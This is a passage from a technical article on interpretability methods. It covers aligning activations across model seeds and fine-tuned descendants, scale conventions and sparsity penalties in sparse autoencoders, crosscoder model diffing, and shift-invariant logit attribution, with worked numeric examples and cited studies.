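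The strengths of individual features are better evidence, because such noise would not reproduce them token by token. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's strengths in two models from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers real shared structure, but much less than the explained variance suggests. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the higher correlations, because the rotation has about 131,000 free parameters and was fitted to 33.5 million activation values, though McCann reports no test on fresh text.

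Fitting a separate rotation at each layer also allows more transformations than the gauge freedom does, because equivalent versions of a transformer must share one rotation across all layers. Comparing the rotations fitted at different layers for the same pair of models would show whether they match.

McCann tested steering vectors only without rotation, and they changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much in other Pythia seeds as in the original. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer but measured it with KL divergence, which has no sign and so can't show that the effect was reversed.

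### Fine-tuned descendants keep their coordinates

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, so there is usually no need to fit a map between parent and child. When Sweeney matched coordinates between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its descendant Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 96.2 per cent kept the same index. In several pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, every coordinate did. The coordinates' values changed more than their positions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the median absolute correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30.

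Inherited coordinates can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every index, compared with 91.5 per cent of indices for the related Coder model and 0.2 per cent for the older Qwen2-1.5B.

Sweeney then carried SAEs and sentiment steering vectors between the base and mathematical models:

| Test | Identity | Signed permutation | Rotation | Made on the target model |
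|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE error, base to maths (lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.942 | 1.115 | 0.329 |
| Steering effect, base to maths | 1.176 | 1.144 | 1.342 | 1.716 |
| Steering effect, maths to base | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 1.433 |

The SAE error is the share of variance the reconstruction misses, so the rotated SAE did worse than predicting the mean. The identity is a rotation, so the fitted rotation should have matched the activations at least as well as the identity did on the text used to fit it. A closer overall fit evidently doesn't guarantee that an SAE will keep working. Sweeney left out the first two tokens of each sequence and the longest 1 per cent of vectors, which may partly explain why rotation looked so much better in McCann's test.

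Even with the coordinates left alone, the SAE's error was twice that of an SAE trained on the mathematical model. The coordinates had hardly moved, so this gap reflects a real change that fine-tuning made to the activations.

#### Following coordinates through training

A poor match between two final checkpoints can come from the matching method. Sweeney applied a known relabelling of coordinates to each of nine copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps. Matching the final checkpoints of two runs directly recovered 60.3 per cent of coordinates on average. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and chaining the results through the shared parent recovered 91.1 per cent, and reusing the original relabelling recovered all of them.

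The chained maps also preserved 80.5 per cent of the effect of a steering vector extracted from the target model, compared with 18.4 per cent for maps fitted directly from the parent to each final checkpoint.

However, chaining can fail badly because one bad match spoils every later one. On Llama-3.2-1B, it recovered 66.9 per cent of coordinates, while direct matching recovered 70.3 per cent. In the worst run, two of the 750 matches were faulty, and each displaced more than 1,900 of the model's 2,048 coordinates. When the models' history is known, the inherited coordinates are safer than any fitted map.

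### Separate pretraining runs

Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width but come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted a single map to activations from three layers and tested it on held-out text:

| Map | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Identity | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Regularized linear map | 0.467 |

Sweeney first scaled every coordinate to variance 1. For every map except the linear one, R² is then about 2r − 1, where r is roughly the average correlation between predicted and actual coordinates. This gives an r of 0.01 for the identity, 0.14 for the signed permutation and 0.57 for the rotation. Unlike a linear map, a rotation can't shrink uncertain predictions towards the mean. Multiplying the rotation's predictions by 0.57 would raise R² from 0.146 to about 0.33.

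The scaling can also make rotations fit worse. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 100, and the second model is an exact copy rotated by 45 degrees. Its coordinates each have a variance of 50.5, and their correlation is 0.98. After scaling, no rotation can turn the first model's uncorrelated coordinates into the second's correlated ones. A general linear map can, so its score of 0.467 is the fairer guide. That score would have been close to 1 if the Qwen models had been rotated copies.

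A few coordinates did match reliably. Sweeney kept only those that had the same partner and sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Across three pairs of separately trained models, these made up 0.5 to 3.1 per cent of coordinates.

To test whether the matches were causal, Sweeney changed a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other, then compared the effects on the logits. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, the effects had an average correlation of 0.185 with the correct sign and −0.010 without it. The sign differences are therefore real, but even these selected coordinates have only loosely similar effects.

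### Aligning models before merging them

Merging two models by averaging their weights also requires compatible coordinates. Suppose a one-dimensional attention head has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, and an equivalent head has −2 and −3. Both products are 6, but averaging the weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged head's attention scores are all zero.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) rotates the weights inside attention heads to match models before averaging them, which improved the merged models. The rotations cancel within each head, so each model still computes the same function, and the method doesn't require the residual streams to line up by rotation.

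Sweeney measured how much alignment helps with two 10-million-parameter models trained from different seeds. Interpolating linearly between their weights raised the loss by as much as 1.68 above the linear interpolation of their losses. Permuting the residual coordinates first reduced this barrier to 0.66, and also flipping signs reduced it to 0.42. By contrast, two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B could be averaged without any alignment.

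### How much of the disagreement is real

Differences in coordinates explain almost none of the disagreement between models with a common parent. They explain nearly all of the mismatch between separately trained models before alignment, but a large difference remains afterwards. In the Qwen comparison, a linear map left 53 per cent of the scaled variance unexplained. This figure isn't a direct measure of how differently the models work, because it weights minor and major coordinates equally and comes from fitting one map to three layers.

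McCann's toy models give a cleaner comparison because their outputs were almost identical, with an average KL divergence below 0.0002. McCann aligned the models using permitted changes to the heads, neurons and residual stream, then replaced one component at a time with its average output. The effects of these replacements correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds. If the models had been equivalent versions of one network, correct alignment would have made the effects match. Some of the gap may come from imperfect alignment, since a better search roughly halved the largest remaining weight error, but the models probably do distribute the computation differently across their components.

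SAE features may also differ because the SAEs split up the same activations differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but some almost never did. These unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognize unstable features by their direction worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs had often learned different axes for the same subspace.

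An analyst comparing features across models needs a baseline from several SAEs trained on a single model with different random seeds. If two of these SAEs share only 42 per cent of their features, then finding that two models share 40 per cent is almost no evidence that the models differ.

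## Setting the scale of a feature dictionary

An analyst can write even a single trained SAE in many equivalent ways, because each of its features has an arbitrary scale. For an activation x, the SAE computes a strength f_i for each feature and a reconstruction x̂:

f_i = ReLU(x · e_i + b_i)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here e_i is the feature's encoder direction, b_i its encoder bias, d_i its decoder vector and b_dec a bias shared by all features. As with a ReLU neuron, multiplying e_i and b_i by a positive number c and dividing d_i by c multiplies the strength by c but leaves the feature's contribution, f_i d_i, unchanged. For example, a decoder vector (3, 4) with strength 2 contributes (6, 8), and so does (0.6, 0.8) with strength 10.

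Here the freedom belongs to the analyst's tool, so rescaling a feature doesn't change the network under study at all.

### Penalizing strength

An SAE should explain each activation with few features, so its training loss usually includes a sparsity penalty. The simplest version adds up the strengths:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. In the example above, the sum of strengths is 2 in the first version and 10 in the second, although both make the same contribution. Training can therefore lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features. If every decoder vector becomes 1,000 times longer and every strength 1,000 times smaller, the reconstruction and the number of active features stay the same, but the penalty becomes 1,000 times smaller.

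Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* prevented this by keeping every decoder vector at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced that rule with a penalty on strength times decoder length:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The decoder vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the penalized quantity is now 2 × 5 = 10 in one version and 10 × 1 = 10 in the other. Lengthening the decoder vector no longer lowers the penalty, so its length can vary freely during training.

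After training, Anthropic converts the SAE to unit-length decoders by multiplying each feature's encoder weights and bias by ‖d_i‖ and dividing its decoder vector by the same number, which leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Because this conversion is always possible, the unit-length rule and the new penalty have the same lowest achievable loss. Anthropic nevertheless considered the new penalty its most important change to SAE training. Its earlier setup often produced higher losses, inactive features or near-duplicates in large dictionaries. If the new penalty helped, it must have made good solutions easier to find.

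#### Shrinkage

Both rules make features too weak. Suppose a unit-length feature should contribute 10 along its own direction. If it is the only active feature, training minimizes (10 − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's strength and λ is the weight of the penalty on strength. The minimum is at f = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 5, the strength is 7.5, so the reconstruction is 25 per cent too small. With the same λ, a feature that should contribute 2.5 or less gets a strength of zero.

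This effect, called shrinkage or feature suppression, doesn't depend on the feature's scale. With a decoder vector of length 5 and the norm-weighted penalty, the strength falls from 2 to 1.5, and the contribution is again 7.5. An analyst can multiply the strength by 4/3 to restore the full 10, but this changes the SAE's output, so the corrected SAE is not equivalent to the original.

### Thresholds and TopK

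Newer SAEs often replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs its input z if z is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Each feature learns its own threshold. Rescaling still works if the threshold moves too, because:

JumpReLU_cθ(cz) = c · JumpReLU_θ(z)

Rescaling by a factor of 10 changes a feature's threshold from 3 to 30 and its strength from 4 to 40, but the feature still fires on exactly the same inputs. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic store the logarithm of each threshold, so rescaling by a factor of c adds log c to the stored value.

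*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models and penalizes the number of active features instead of their strengths. Rescaling doesn't change this count, so lengthening the decoder doesn't lower the penalty, and the penalty doesn't directly shrink active features. Scale can still affect training, because JumpReLU training adjusts a threshold using the inputs that fall in a narrow band around it. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) lists the width of this band among the settings a researcher has to choose. The width is in units of feature strength, so the same setting covers relatively fewer inputs for a feature with a larger scale.

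TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths at each token. Suppose k is 1 and two features with unit-length decoder vectors have strengths of 3 and 2, so the SAE keeps the first. If an analyst doubles the second feature's strength to 4 and halves its decoder vector, the SAE keeps the second feature instead, and the reconstruction changes. The relative scales of the features therefore affect what a TopK SAE computes. Rescaling all the features by the same factor doesn't change the reconstruction, and neither does rescaling individual features if the SAE ranks them by strength times decoder length.

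A common variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how researchers convert such an SAE to JumpReLU after training, with one threshold for all features. Individual features can then be rescaled freely again, but only if each one gets its own threshold.

#### When nothing penalizes strength

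Even with decoder lengths fixed, a TopK SAE can divide a large activation among features in different ways. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the residual stream. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along that direction. One unit-length feature aligned with the direction reconstructs the component exactly at strength 10. Two unit-length features at 60 degrees on either side, each with strength 10, also reconstruct it exactly. Each adds 5 along the direction, and their sideways parts of 8.66 cancel. TopK doesn't favour either solution as long as k is large enough to include both features. A penalty on total strength favours the aligned feature, because its total is 10 rather than 20.

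Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Adding a strength penalty to the TopK loss raised the proportion of top-50 features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 per cent.

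Removing a feature has the same effect whatever its scale, so this ranking is the same in every equivalent version of one SAE, but it still failed to reproduce across seeds. Removing one of the two features in the example leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which can damage the model even if the removed feature represents nothing in particular. In four models, removing only the sideways part accounted for 88 to 100 per cent of the average rise in loss.

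### The size of the input

The penalty weight λ also has a scale. Suppose an analyst multiplies all the activations by c before training. An SAE with the same encoder and decoder directions, but with its biases multiplied by c, then produces strengths and reconstructions c times larger. Its loss is:

‖cx − cx̂‖² + λ Σ_i c f_i = c² (‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c) Σ_i f_i)

The factor c² in front doesn't affect which SAE is best, so training on the enlarged activations with penalty λ has the same solution as training on the originals with penalty λ/c. The same holds for the norm-weighted penalty. A penalty that counts active features doesn't grow with c, so the equivalent value on the originals is λ/c². TopK has no λ, so a given k means the same number of active features at any scale.

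In the shrinkage example, λ = 5 reduces every strength by 2.5. This is a quarter of a strength of 10 but only a fortieth of a strength of 100, so the penalty has a weaker relative effect when inputs are larger.

Anthropic reported how much λ matters for SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| λ | Active features per input | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
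| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

If the activations had been five times larger, a setting of 10 would have acted like 2, giving about 82 active features instead of 9. Activations differ by about this much within GPT-2 XL, whose residual stream grows by a factor of 4.9 between layers 5 and 41. A penalty of 5 at layer 41 therefore acts like a penalty of about 1 would without that growth. An analyst who used the same setting at every layer might conclude that later layers represent more concepts at once, when the penalty on their SAEs was effectively weaker.

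To prevent this, Anthropic multiplies each dataset by a constant that makes the average activation length √n, where n is the number of coordinates in an activation. This scale is also a convention. For a model of width 4,096, the average length is 64, so λ = 5 is equivalent to λ = 0.08 on activations with an average length of 1. Two published values of λ are comparable only if the researchers scaled their data the same way.

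*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that input normalization also reduced feature suppression. One reason, suggested by the derivation, may be that enlarging the inputs without changing λ weakens the penalty. A fair comparison should therefore use SAEs with the same sparsity rather than the same λ.

As with centring, an analyst has to scale the activations the same way when using the SAE as when training it. If the activations were divided by 10 for training, the analyst can instead multiply the SAE's biases and thresholds by 10 and use it on unscaled activations.

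Multiplying the data by a constant c doesn't affect the proportion of variance that an SAE explains, because the error and the variance are both multiplied by c². But this proportion can be misleading when one direction contains most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance while missing 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Multiplying the data by a constant can't fix this, because it scales the variance inside and outside that direction equally.

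### What changes with a feature's scale

For a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, rescaling individual features has these effects:

| Quantity | Same after rescaling? |
|---|---|
| Vector the feature adds to the reconstruction | Yes |
| Inputs on which the feature fires | Yes |
| Effect of removing the feature | Yes |
| Strength times decoder length | Yes |
| Strength as a share of the feature's own maximum | Yes |
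| Cosine between two decoder vectors | Yes |
| Strength | No |
| Which feature at a token has the highest strength | No |
| Threshold | No |
| Effect of adding one unit of the feature | No |
| Distance between two decoder vectors | No |

For example, suppose one feature has decoder vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and strength 2, while another has a unit-length decoder vector and strength 6. The second has the higher strength, but the first makes the larger contribution, 10 compared with 6. With unit-length decoders, strength equals the size of the contribution. Published SAEs often come with lists of the most active features for a text, and these lists are only meaningful if the reader knows the decoder lengths.

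#### Units for steering

Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its decoder vector, called the dose, to the model's activations. A dose of 4 adds a vector of length 20 if the decoder vector is (3, 4), and one of length 4 if it is (0.6, 0.8). Readers therefore need to know the decoder vector's length to tell how large a change a reported dose makes.

One solution is to measure doses in multiples of the feature's highest strength on a reference set of texts. Rescaling the feature by c multiplies this maximum by c and divides the decoder vector by c, so the added vector stays the same. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this unit to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with features related to refusal. When they asked how to make cheese, a dose of 1 on a feature for harmful requests made the model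 say that it could not provide instructions. A feature for stereotypes worked best at a dose of 5, which made the model warn about harmful stereotypes. Equal doses in this unit can therefore have different effects. The maximum also depends on the reference texts.

Analysts can instead match the length of the added vectors or the resulting change in the model's predictions. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices. The study used pairs of sentences, one correctly continued by "is" and the other by "are", and transferred the strengths of 12 grammar-related features from one sentence to the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the strengths from the SAE's own encoder switched the model's preferred word in 175 of 304 cases.

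They then recomputed the strengths by least squares with the same decoder, and rescaled the resulting intervention to match the original. When they matched its total length, 11 of the 175 switches no longer occurred and one new switch appeared elsewhere. When they matched the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the intervention, every outcome stayed the same. The average difference in effect from the original was 0.181 logits with matched length and 0.021 with matched KL divergence.

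Matching KL divergence wasn't always best. On 24 inputs testing "himself" against "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the vector's length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. KL matching also requires running the model on the input being evaluated, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. None of these units depends on the scale of the SAE's features, but the choice between them can still change which intervention appears stronger.

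### Matching features between layers

Analysts often want to follow a feature through a model by finding its counterpart in the next layer's SAE. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs features by comparing SAE weights, without using input texts. It searches for the one-to-one pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between matched weights. This distance depends on each feature's scale, so the method needs a convention for setting that scale.

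One convention scales each feature so that its threshold equals 1. For a JumpReLU SAE, this means dividing the feature's encoder weights and bias by its threshold θ_i and multiplying its decoder vector by θ_i, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. If the decoder vector had length 1 beforehand, its new length equals the old threshold, which is the size of the smallest contribution the feature can make when it fires.

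Folding the thresholds in this way can change the best pairing. Suppose each of two layers has one feature with threshold 1 and one with threshold 10. The cosine is 0.4 between features with equal thresholds and 0.5 between features with different thresholds. With unit-length decoders, the best pairing has the largest sum of cosines, so it matches features with different thresholds (a sum of 1.0, against 0.8 for equal thresholds). After folding, each cosine is weighted by the product of the two thresholds, so the best pairing matches features with equal thresholds (0.4 + 40 = 40.4, against 5 + 5 = 10 for different thresholds).

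Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on SAEs with about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Folded matching gave a lower squared distance than unfolded matching, but this result was close to guaranteed because they measured both distances on folded weights, and folded matching minimizes that distance.

Their other tests are better evidence. They asked a language model whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing, with about 1,600 comparisons per experiment along 100 paths through 16 layers. The model rated folded matching more favourably. Its matched features were also more likely to fire together. Similarity in meaning declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers. In the first ten layers, almost no matched features had the same meaning, perhaps because the SAEs there differed widely in sparsity. For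 example, the average number of active features was 141 at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3.

They attribute the benefit to the thresholds, which grow with the size of the residual stream. But growth that affects a whole layer equally can't change a pairing based on decoders alone, because it multiplies every pairing's score by the same factor. Two other explanations are possible. Folding gives more weight to features with high thresholds within a layer, as in the example. When thresholds are above 1, it also gives decoders more weight relative to encoders. Balagansky and colleagues found that matching by encoders alone worked poorly, while matching by decoders alone worked about as well as using both. Comparing folded and unfolded matching on decoders alone would help separate these explanations.

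### Crosscoders and features that seem new

A wrong conclusion about scale is most likely when an analyst compares decoder lengths between models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder partly to find out what fine-tuning adds to a model. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models and computes one shared set of strengths, but has a separate decoder for each model. Its loss is:

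‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

If only the chat model uses a feature, its base decoder vector should have length zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_i = ‖d_i,chat‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖)

A relative norm of 0.5 indicates a shared feature, 1 a feature specific to the chat model, and 0 a feature specific to the base model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. Most of these model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

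#### The effect of each model's units

Rescaling a crosscoder feature divides both of its decoder vectors by the same number, so R_i doesn't change. But R_i depends on the size of each model's residual stream, which is also a matter of convention. Suppose a shared feature has decoder vectors of length 1 in both models, giving R_i = 0.50. If an analyst replaces the chat model with an equivalent version whose residual stream is twice as large, and converts the crosscoder to match, the chat decoder vector has length 2. R_i rises to 0.67, although neither model's behaviour has changed.

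Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Under this formula, the same doubling moves the feature from 0.50 to 0.75. They call a feature "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which requires its chat decoder vector to be at least five times as long as its base one. A cutoff of 0.9 on R would require the chat vector to be at least nine times as long.

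Dividing each model's activations by their typical length before training the dictionary can reduce the dependence on units. This is sensible because the models' own normalization layers also divide out the residual stream's size. The median length is safer than the mean, which a few very long vectors can inflate.

#### The effect of the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues argue that the loss itself can make a shared feature look specific to one model in two ways, one of which they call "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature should contribute 10 to the chat model's activation and 2.5 to the base model's, so R should be 0.80. With λ = 5, the penalty lowers each contribution by 2.5, to 7.5 and 0. R is then 1.00 even though the base model contains the feature.

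The other is "latent decoupling", in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features. Suppose a shared feature has strength 2 and decoder vectors of length 3 in both models. Its penalty, leaving out λ, is 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. The crosscoder could instead use two features of strength 2, one that writes only to the base model and one that writes only to the chat model. Each has a penalty of 2 × 3 = 6, so the total is still 12. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss doesn't favour the single shared feature.

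To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimizes Σ_x ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

Here h_base(x) is the base model's activation on input x. They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, and use the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 100 inputs. Then ν is 0.6 if the base model contains the same vector on 60 of them and nothing along that direction on the others, or if it contains the vector on all 100 at 60 per cent of its size.

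Fitting the feature to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct reveals complete shrinkage. Fitting it to the base reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other features have already added the missing vector to that reconstruction.

#### The results and the fix

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One used the penalty above, which they call L1, and the other used BatchTopK, with about 100 active features per input in both. They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, counting a feature as falsely labelled if ν was above 0.6:

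| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK puts no penalty on decoder length, so it doesn't push the weaker decoder vector to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which favors one shared feature over two separate ones because the shared feature counts only once toward the limit.

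The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled far fewer features as specific than the L1 crosscoder did, but more of its top-ranked features passed a strict test of specificity. Among the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK features passed, compared with 13 of the L1 features.

They also tested whether the features explain the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of features' chat contributions to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far its predictions were from the original chat model's. For BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6 per cent. For L1, ranking by Latent Scaling identified the more useful features, but ranking by Δ didn't. Using all the features closed 78 per cent of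 the gap for both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK one, but its decoder lengths didn't show which features captured it.

#### Separating the two causes

Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's activations were larger than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat end. This difference in scale can't explain most of the false labels. It would have to be at least fivefold to make an equally shared feature look chat-only. It would also move every feature in the same direction, but the L1 crosscoder labelled 1,437 features as specific to the base model. Rescaling can't change a decoder vector of length zero either. The false labels must come mainly from the sparsity penalty, as the improvement with BatchTopK confirms.

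The units can still influence which features the penalty removes. In the shrinkage example, doubling the base model's activations before training raises the base contribution from 2.5 to 5. The penalty then lowers it to 2.5, which is 1.25 in the original units, and R is 0.86 instead of 1.00. Latent Scaling also depends on units. Doubling the chat model's activations and decoder vectors halves ν, so a feature's ratio of 0.6 would drop to 0.3 and the feature would look more specific. BatchTopK crosscoders rank features by strength times the sum of their two decoder lengths, so enlarging one model's activations favours the features that matter most to that model. Both models therefore still need to be on a common scale, even with a different sparsity method.

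The best penalty also depends on the analyst's aim. Penalizing strength made important features more reproducible in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, but in crosscoders it created thousands of false differences between models.

Ordinary crosscoders leave the choice between shared and specific features to training, and two follow-ups address this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that researchers assess exclusivity only afterwards, from the relative decoder norms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead divides the features into shared, A-specific and B-specific groups before training. For each specific group, it fixes the other model's decoder vectors at zero. These zeros don't depend on units, and the error in reconstructing one model can't push the other model's specific features towards being shared. But because the method assumes the zeros, they aren't evidence that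 the other model lacks the concept. A concept that both models contain could still end up in both specific groups, and an analyst would need a test like Latent Scaling to find it.

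## Reading layers and components as token predictions

An analyst can describe a feature, an attention head or a whole layer by the tokens it makes more likely. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the amounts that each component adds directly. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate layer's output, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. Both methods produce logits, whose zero point is a convention.

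### Choosing a baseline for attribution

Adding the same number k to every logit doesn't change any probability, because e^k cancels:

e^(z_t + k) / Σ_s e^(z_s + k) = e^k e^(z_t) / (e^k Σ_s e^(z_s)) = p_t

A component that adds equally to every logit therefore has no direct effect on the prediction, but it can still look like the largest contributor. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. Component A adds (5, 5, 5) to their logits, B adds (2, 0, −2) and C adds (3, 3, −6). An analyst who wants to explain token 1 can score the components in several ways:

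| Score for token 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Minus the mean over all tokens | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Minus the logit of token 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Minus the mean weighted by probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The raw logit ranks A first, although A doesn't change the probabilities. Every other score subtracts a weighted average of the component's contributions to the logits, with weights that add up to 1, so a constant added to every logit cancels. Shift invariance rules out the raw score but allows any such set of weights, and the choice of weights determines whether B or C ranks higher.

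The two methods give different results because they compare token 1 with different things. Subtracting the plain mean compares it with an average token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and in most contexts nearly all of them are implausible, so a component can score well by suppressing words the model would never have produced. C gets its score of 3 this way, by pushing token 3 down. Subtracting the logit of token 2 measures how much a component contributes to the model's preference for token 1 over token 2, which suits a task with two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John". C scores zero on this measure because it raises both candidates equally.

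The probability-weighted score measures how quickly the log-probability of token 1 rises when the analyst strengthens the component slightly. If c_s is what the component adds to token s, and the analyst multiplies the component by 1 + ε, the derivative at ε = 0 is:

d log p_t / dε = c_t − Σ_s p_s c_s

This score depends on the rest of the model because other components affect the probabilities. The weights in the table are for a model in which components besides A, B and C also contribute. If A, B and C were the whole model, the logits would be (10, 8, −3) and the probabilities about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. B would then score 0.24 and C almost nothing, because token 3 would already have almost no probability for C to remove.

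### Centring the unembedding

Centring the unembedding makes the vocabulary mean the default baseline for logits. TransformerLens subtracts ū, the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, from each token's unembedding vector u_t, which shifts every logit at a position by the same amount. The stated reason is that analysts will be less misled by "components that just add something to every logit".

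In the logit lens, centring doesn't change the ranking of tokens or their probabilities at any layer. It changes a plot of one token's logit across layers, because the mean logit differs from layer to layer. For example, if a token's raw logit rises from 4 to 9 between two layers while the mean logit rises from 0 to 7, the centred logit falls from 4 to 2. To avoid this dependence on centring, an analyst can plot the token's log-probability, its rank, or the difference between its logit and a rival token's.

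The centred logits also contain everything about the logits that can be recovered from the model's outputs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that centred log-probabilities equal centred logits. A log-probability is z_t − log Σ_s e^(z_s), and the second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the mean removes it. For example, the logits (10, 8, −3) give log-probabilities of about (−0.13, −2.13, −13.13), and both lists become (5, 3, −8) after centring. Someone who sees only a model's log-probabilities can therefore recover its centred logits, but not the mean that centring removed.

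#### How the mean logit drifts in training

Because the loss depends only on probabilities, training leaves the mean logit free to drift. The mean logit is the dot product of the final hidden vector with ū, the mean unembedding vector. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and found that the mean logit of the ordinary models diverged at high learning rates. They cite earlier work that attributes the shared shift in the unembedding vectors to Adam's squared-gradient average.

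Many models are trained with z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that z-loss kept the mean logit under control but below zero. The mean is negative because the penalty pushes the denominator towards 1, where each logit equals its log-probability. The average log-probability of 50,304 tokens, the vocabulary size in their experiments, can't exceed −log 50,304, or about −10.8. A raw logit of −5 would then be well above average, while in a model with a mean logit of zero it would be below average. Raw logits from two models, or from two checkpoints of one model, are therefore not comparable until the analyst subtracts a baseline.

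Some models transform their logits before the softmax in a way that breaks shift invariance, so centring their unembedding changes their predictions. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 30 and 0 become 22.8 and 0, a gap of 22.8. Centring the same logits first gives 15 and −15, which become 13.9 and −13.9, a gap of 27.7.

Rounding is the other limit. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The token with the higher logit should have a probability of 0.142, but if low-precision arithmetic rounds 128.5 to 128, its probability drops to 0.091. If the logits were first shifted down by 128, to 0.5 and 0, low-precision arithmetic would preserve the difference.

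### Applying the final gain and bias correctly

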